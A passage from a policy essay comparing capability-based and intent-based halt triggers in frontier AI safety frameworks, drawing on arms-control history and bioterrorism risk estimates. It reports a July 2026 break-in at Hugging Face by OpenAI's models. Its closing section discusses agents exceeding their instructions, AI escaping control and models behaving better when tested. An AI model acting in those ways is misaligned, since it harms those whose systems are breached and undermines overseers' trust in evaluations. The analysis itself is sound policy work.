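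Zhang thinks developers should describe attackers much more precisely, and proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list does not include what attackers want or how many there are. This makes sense for designing a test, since a company can recruit participants with a given education but not people who want to commit mass murder.

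### The Shanghai framework and official guidance

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a framework that analyses each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. An attacker would come under threat source. In the framework, "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are scenarios that could lead to them.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the method to 18 models. None crossed a red line, but the lab could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Its tests in these areas measured what models knew, whether they could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and how often they refused dangerous questions. Ideas about attackers therefore influenced which tests the lab ran, but no test measured how common such attackers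 were. The lab wrote that stronger claims about biology and chemistry would need detailed threat modelling.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most explicit about intent. The final version, from July 2025, lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the factors that can make a model riskier. Developers who follow it also estimate the probability and severity of harm. But the code doesn't give a rate of attempted attacks or specify how much weight intent should have, so two companies could follow it and reach very different estimates.

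In its draft guidance on misuse, the American standards agency, NIST, asks developers to prepare threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST lets each developer decide how much risk is too much.

| Text | Attackers described | How intent enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Novices, experts, non-state actors | Through the scenario, and explicitly when vetting users |
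| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | People with basic technical training, expert-backed teams | Through the scenario |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Actors with low to medium resources | Through the scenario, and through expected harm |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Small cells, well-resourced expert groups | Through the scenario, with a motive assumed |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | A "threat source" | Through the scenario |
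| EU code of practice | Malicious actors | Explicitly, as number and motivation |
| NIST draft guidance | Actors in threat profiles | Through the scenario |

### Added safeguards or a stop

When a model crosses most of these thresholds, the company must add safeguards but does not have to stop. OpenAI can release a model at the High level once its protections reduce the risk enough. At the Critical level, it also requires protections during development and promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what those protections must be. This does require a halt, but the halt can end as soon as OpenAI has written and met the standard. Under the Shanghai framework, a developer whose model is in the red zone must similarly suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

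Anthropic has weakened its commitment to stop. It had pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now describes safety as "a collective action problem" (quoted in Anterola et al.) because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development dates from 2025, before this change.

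OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company.

Both companies have written down how a rival's behaviour could change what they do, but neither has an equivalent rule for a shortage of attackers. If OpenAI concluded that almost nobody wanted to start an epidemic, the wording of its biological thresholds would stay the same. It could still consider this when judging how likely harm was after safeguards, but it has not published a method for doing so.

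### Proposals to halt

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky proposed a list of "tripwire capabilities", abilities that would require strong protections before a developer went further. One is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The non-expert's intent is part of the scenario, but the trigger does not depend on how many people have that intent. A tripwire is mainly a demand for protections, and the developer would delay deployment or, where necessary, development only if those protections were not ready.

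At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below that point. Companies may set this threshold using capabilities, "estimates of risk", safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, according to the passage quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). A company could therefore keep its promise whether or not it considered the attempt rate. Most companies chose thresholds based on capability, which the paper calls an imperfect proxy for risk.

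The same paper quotes the December 2024 draft of the EU code, which asked companies to state when they would not proceed because they could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". This stop condition depends on risk, unlike OpenAI's Critical level. Under the final code, a developer should go ahead only if it has itself judged the risks acceptable. The factors to consider include the number and motivation of malicious actors, so the code comes closest to a halt trigger that includes intent.

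A public call for AI "red lines" in September 2025 asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its organisers gave examples, such as a ban on AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, but left the final list to governments. Such a ban would apply however few people wanted that help, so whether a system crosses the line would not depend on anyone's intent.

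Draft treaties can avoid the question of intent. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors would need to know only how much computing power a developer had used, not what the model could do or who might misuse it. The organisation mainly fears an AI system that nobody can control.

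| Proposal | What sets it off | How intent enters |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwires (2024) | A dangerous capability without matching protections | Through the scenario |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A threshold that each company chooses | Optionally, through estimates of risk |
| Call for red lines (2025) | A forbidden use or behaviour | Absent |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | The amount of computing used in training | Absent |

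### The Astra pause

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time, in a case about cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI wrote in its framework that the danger came partly from "unilateral actors" who might hack military or industrial systems.

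On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on its own tests over the previous few days and the assessments of experts. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met the requirements could continue.

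OpenAI's announcement contains no estimate of how many people would misuse Astra or how likely they were to try. The company may have made one privately, but its framework didn't require one. A strong enough test result was sufficient grounds to act, and OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as two separate signs of growing risk. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company had also paused some training of its most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing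 costs. In the framework's 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The halt trigger had delayed some work for a few weeks and led to more safeguards.

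Intent did affect which users could access which capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes restrictions that let users OpenAI trusted do more with the model than the general public could. The company also warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Such mistakes can happen because the safeguards have to infer what users want from what they type.

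An estimate of intent would probably have made little difference to the pause, because many people want to break into computers. The decision would be harder if OpenAI rated a model Critical in biology, where the number of would-be attackers might be tiny and the harm far greater. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical in any category, so there was no earlier decision about biology for comparison.

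OpenAI's later pauses had less to do with human attackers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that OpenAI was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company had begun to require stronger evidence during training that models behave as intended, and after the Hugging Face break-in it thought the most advanced models should train without live internet access.

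## Should a halt trigger measure capability alone?

OpenAI paused work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, without publishing any estimate of how many people would misuse it. Defence analysts usually consider both. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their rule of thumb to a 1958 article by J. David Singer, an American political scientist:

*perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

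Because the two factors multiply, the threat disappears if either falls to zero. Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, proposed reducing capability by having countries hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the threat eventually faded because intent fell, when the Soviet Union collapsed. But Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and when its relations with the West broke down again, it did not need a new arsenal to be threatening. The formula describes the threat at a single moment, and someone who already has the means can acquire the intent later.

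Unlike a capability-only trigger, a risk-based trigger also accounts for how many people want to cause mass casualties. Which is better depends partly on how well anyone can estimate that intent. Arms control offers some experience of trying to do without such estimates.

### Nuclear and biological arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The standard agreement, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes, gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Inspectors measure the material themselves and compare their results with what the country has declared. Nuclear Engineering International describes this accounting as the agency's basic method, supported by containment and surveillance.

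The method suits nuclear material unusually well. The IAEA (1983) explained in a booklet on its safeguards that most nuclear materials, unlike poison gases or bacteria, are easy to detect and measure accurately. In the early years nuclear materials were also scarce and expensive, and only a few countries had them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves judgments about intent to others. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to just short of weapons grade, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, but that he saw no sign Iran wanted one. American strikes had hit Iran's nuclear centre at Isfahan that June. Grossi told CNN that countries such as the United States and Israel might have had the impression that Iran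 was heading straight for a weapon, but that the IAEA was "not in the business of judging intentions", as Asianet Newsable reported. People who accepted the agency's figures still disagreed about what the uranium was for.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same freezer of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine institute and illegal in a weapons laboratory. The convention has no inspectors to check what the anthrax is for. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban based on purpose can fail when nobody can verify the purpose.

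Nuclear treaties also depend on purpose. Countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for power stations and, according to the 1983 booklet, may even use nuclear energy in submarines. But a country with a forbidden purpose usually needs a lot of material, which inspectors can weigh. For AI, a capability test might serve as a similar stand-in for purpose, but a poorer one, because a test score is a much rougher measure than a weight, and a model, unlike uranium, can be copied very easily.

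Counting nuclear material has failed too. In 1983 the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been meeting its safeguards obligations when Israel bombed an Iraqi research centre in 1981. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme. Since the early 1990s, the agency has relied less on routine accounting of declared material and has gained extra legal powers to detect what countries conceal (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). A halt trigger for AI would also miss concealed models if inspectors tested only those that developers chose to show them.

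Countries can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. The IAEA expected that other governments might take such a notice as a declaration of intent to build a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Reasons to measure capability alone

Developers can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, and outsiders can repeat the tests, but nobody can test how many people will want to start an epidemic next year. Capability tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, however, as the computer scientist David Krueger told the Canadian parliament in a speech that Zhang quotes. In February 2026, Anthropic warned in relation to Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the company's next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A capability-only trigger would therefore need a rule for inconclusive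 tests. If an inconclusive result counts as crossing the threshold, as it did for the precautionary labels, some halts will be unnecessary.

Intent is also hidden and can change quickly. Shoko Asahara went from forbidding his followers to kill to ordering a biological weapon in about three years, and nobody outside Aum Shinrikyo noticed. If a developer learned of such a change, it could cut off users or tighten filters on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Zhang reports that when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical problems in biology. Anyone who releases weights because few people want to misuse them is relying on this to remain true for as long as copies exist.

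Rival governments could check each other's models more easily than each other's estimates of intent. They could agree on a set of tests and have inspectors run them on both sides' models. Estimates of intent would rest on secret intelligence that no agency would want to share with a rival. Each government could also claim that its own users were unusually trustworthy. The IAEA avoids arguments of this kind because its safeguards must not discriminate between states.

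Even so, checking AI capability would be harder than weighing uranium, since a developer could hide a model or train it to do badly on the tests. Computing power is easier to count, which is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on it, but it is a less direct measure of the danger, because a large training run can produce a model that knows little about viruses.

Finally, a single attacker may be enough to cause mass casualties. Luca Righetti's central estimate in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is that an epidemic started by a lone actor would kill 2.5 million people. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so each release would cause 500,000 deaths on average. Even one release every 500 years would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. This is a good reason to act before the first attack, but a weaker reason to ignore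 intent, because expected deaths would still be a hundred times higher with one release every five years.

### Reasons to include intent

A halt delays useful work as well as dangerous work, so its benefit has to outweigh the delay. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI case at about $100 billion, which he says would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. If the attempt rate were ten times lower, his estimate would fall to about 1,200 extra deaths a year, valued at about $10 billion. A year-long halt that cost $50 billion (a hypothetical figure) would be worth it in the first case but not the second, even though a capability test would give the same result in both.

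Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research organisation, made a related criticism of company thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They argued that companies mostly considered whether a model could cause great harm and neglected how likely the harm was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, because malicious people might not get access to the model or society might improve its defences.

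False alarms could also reduce political support for halts. If no epidemic followed a halt, supporters would say it had worked, and opponents would say nothing would have happened anyway. The opponents would usually seem right, because on Righetti's figures, two years without an epidemic would be about 98% likely in the AI case even without a halt. Including intent in the trigger would reduce this problem only if it led to fewer halts, since the years after a justified halt would look the same as those after a mistaken one. It is unknown how much a false alarm would reduce support, because no government has yet ordered a halt of this kind.

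The remaining argument for a risk-based trigger is that the same capability carries different risks depending on who gains it. This principle seems to support such a trigger strongly, but the numbers support it less.

### Experts and novices

Suppose two models each enable 100,000 more people to build and release a virus. One helps only biologists with doctorates, and the other helps only novices. Suppose also that a capability-only trigger halts any model that enables more than 50,000 additional people to attack, and that a risk-based trigger halts any model expected to cause more than 10,000 deaths a year.

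The table below compares the triggers under two assumptions about intent. The first uses Righetti's estimates of the yearly attempt rate, 0.3 per million for people with biology doctorates and, in his AI case, 0.02 per million for people without a science degree. The second uses the invented rates from the earlier discussion of Dario Amodei's argument, 0.1 per million for experts and one per million for the public. In both, a release causes 500,000 deaths on average.

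| | Model that helps experts | Model that helps novices |
|---|---|---|
| People newly able to attack | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Capability-only trigger | Halt | Halt |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti's rates | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-based trigger, Righetti's rates | Halt | No halt |
| Expected deaths a year, alternative rates | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Risk-based trigger, alternative rates | No halt | Halt |

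The capability-only trigger halts both models, while the risk-based trigger halts only one. Which one it halts depends on whether the regulator assumes that experts or novices are more willing to attack. Nobody has measured which group is more willing, and Righetti's reviewers disagreed about it. If the regulator guessed wrong, the risk-based trigger would halt the safer model and allow the more dangerous one.

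Actual company thresholds would also treat the two models differently, because many of them specify who receives the help. A threshold for help to novices would apply to the second model but not the first. Choosing novices as the group to worry about involves a judgement about who is likely to attack, or at least about how many such people there are. Raman and colleagues note more generally that capability thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. Estimates of intent may therefore still affect the choice of what a capability-only trigger tests, even though the test itself doesn't include them.

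### Using risk to set the capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model like Righetti's to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level. Those capabilities would become the thresholds, and decisions about a particular AI model would depend mainly on capability tests. Intent would affect where the thresholds are set, but nobody would have to estimate it again each time a developer finished a model.

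For biological attacks, the calculation could look like this:

*additional able people allowed = accepted yearly chance of an epidemic ÷ (attempt rate × chance that a release becomes an epidemic)*

Other industries already have figures for acceptable risk. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British authorities treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one in a million as acceptable, for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The table below applies these two limits to an epidemic, using Righetti's 20% chance that a release takes off and his range of attempt rates for science graduates. The calculation is an illustration and appears in neither source.

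| Attempts per million able people a year | Limit of one epidemic in 10,000 years | Limit of one epidemic in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,700 more able people | 17 |
| 0.03 | 17,000 | 170 |
| 0.003 | 170,000 | 1,700 |

Scarce intent does raise the permitted capability, tenfold for every tenfold fall in the attempt rate, but all these limits are strict. Righetti's AI case adds about 890,000 able people, more than five times the highest limit in the table. A model with that effect would exceed the limit even if would-be attackers were ten times rarer than his central estimate. For a danger that large, the two kinds of trigger would lead to the same decision.

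They could disagree about weaker models, but that disagreement would be hard to settle by experiment. If 17,000 more of Righetti's 20 million science graduates became able to attack, the share who are able would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 2025 laboratory trial was designed to detect a gain of more than 20 points, and a trial able to detect a tenth of a point would need well over 100,000 people. A regulator using such strict limits would therefore have to act on weaker evidence, such as written tests and expert judgement.

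The limits might also be unsuitable for AI. AI could bring much larger benefits than transporting a lorry-load of chlorine, which would justify accepting more risk, but an epidemic could kill far more than 1,000 people, which would justify accepting less. On Righetti's figures, the chance of an epidemic without AI is 0.15% a year, already fifteen times the higher limit. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit only to the increase that AI causes. They warn that the choice of baseline matters. If each company counted the danger its rivals were about to create as part of the baseline, every company could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

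They recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. For example, if an estimate exceeded the limit, a company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Their main reason is that the estimates are very unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and neither companies nor governments know enough to fill in the formula properly on their own. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many malicious people there are and what they want.

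Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates of the attempt rate. If a halt depends on that rate, a developer that wants to continue only needs to find an expert who thinks terrorists are rare. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, so that no one person controls the overall estimate. Similarly, whoever estimates the attempt rate should not know how close a model is to the limit.

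Choosing how far ahead to estimate risk is also difficult. Twelve months would fit a company's business year, but the same paper notes that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A risk estimate for the year after release could therefore leave out most of the people who began a project because of the model.

Raman and colleagues would handle such uncertainty by building a margin of safety into the thresholds. In the table above, a regulator whose best estimate was 0.03 attempts per million might use the row for 0.3 instead, which would make the limit ten times stricter. The margin would allow for some rise in intent after release, but it would also bring back some of the unnecessary halts that including intent was meant to avoid.

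### Four designs for a trigger

A halt trigger could take intent into account in several ways, or ignore it. The four designs below differ in who has to estimate intent and when.

| Design | What sets off a halt | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | A test shows that the model gives a specified amount of help | Halts models that almost nobody would misuse |
| Capability with a fixed allowance for intent | The model makes more people able to attack than a limit based on an attempt rate agreed in advance | The agreed rate may be wrong, or become wrong |
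| Capability plus observed attempts | The model passes the test and investigators also find a set number of serious plots | Acts too late |
| Expected harm | The estimated yearly harm exceeds a limit | The answer depends on who makes the estimate |

A trigger based on capability alone is the simplest to verify and the hardest to dispute. Its drawbacks depend on what the halt involves. Stopping public release for a month while a developer adds safeguards would be tolerable even if the alarm were false, but a ban on all further training would need much better evidence that the danger was real. A rule could therefore use capability alone to trigger short pauses and consider intent before extending them.

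The calculation in the previous section produces roughly a fixed allowance for intent. If the allowance is the same for everyone, it moves the threshold for all models, and the trigger still cannot distinguish a model that helps experts from one that helps novices. Separate allowances would distinguish them, but someone would again have to guess which group is more willing. The advantage is that the guess is public and nobody can change it to suit a particular model. Governments could review the allowance every few years, but it could be badly out of date by then, since jihadist attacks in the West tripled within a decade. The allowance should also account for people who would want a weapon only once it became easier to make.

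**Observed attempts** are the most direct evidence of intent, and a trigger based on them would avoid halting development over a danger that never appears. But attempts are too rare and too well hidden to provide a timely signal. Righetti's rates imply that about 2.6 people a year make a serious attempt at baseline and about 5.2 in his AI case. If one in ten attempts became known, investigators would expect 1.3 known cases in five years at baseline and 2.6 with AI. A trigger set at three known cases in five years would give a false alarm in about 14% of baseline periods and miss a real doubling of attempts about half the time. Lowering the threshold to one case would catch most real increases, but it would give a false alarm in nearly three of every four baseline periods.

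The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a halt after the third plot would not remove copies people already had. It would be better to base the trigger on capability and tighten it if a surprising number of plots appeared. An absence of plots would never be enough reason to relax it.

**Expected harm** is the best measure in theory, since it includes everything that matters. It can compare a common but limited danger, such as fraud, with a rare and enormous one, which Koessler and colleagues count as an advantage because companies could then divide their safety spending sensibly between risks. But Righetti's 90% range for his AI case runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the limit were anywhere between those numbers, two reasonable people could reach opposite decisions about the same AI model. He also notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and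 John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

Much of that range comes from factors other than intent, such as how many people an epidemic would kill. A perfect estimate of the attempt rate would therefore narrow the range but would not make expected harm a precise trigger.

### Harm without a human attacker

All four designs assume that the danger comes from people who want to cause harm, but people can also cause harm by accident. A model that made 100,000 more people able to work with dangerous viruses would increase the chance of a laboratory leak even if every one of them was trying to develop a vaccine. That chance would depend on how many people handle the viruses and how careful they are, not on the attempt rate. A trigger that lowered its estimate of harm because malicious people are rare would wrongly lower its estimate of accidental harm too.

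AI agents can also cause harm that no person intended. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems might escape human control and do large-scale damage on their own, though they called this a more speculative concern. Counting the people who wanted to attack Hugging Face would not have helped predict the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Singer's formula would have put the threat at zero if it included only human intent.

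A better estimate for agents would multiply the number of tasks they carry out by the chance that a task leads to a serious incident. If, to use invented numbers, agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 ended in a break-in, there would be ten break-ins a day from behaviour too rare for most tests to detect. A low rate is much less reassuring for agents than for people, because a company can start another million tasks whenever it has the computing power.

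Developers can investigate this rate by running the same agent thousands of times in a closed environment and counting how often it exceeds its instructions, which nobody can do with would-be terrorists. The count may be too low if the agent behaves better when it is being tested, which Raman and colleagues treat as a separate risk called evaluation deception. A halt trigger for agents would therefore need its own tests and its own margin of safety, and evidence that few people want mass casualties would not justify relaxing either.
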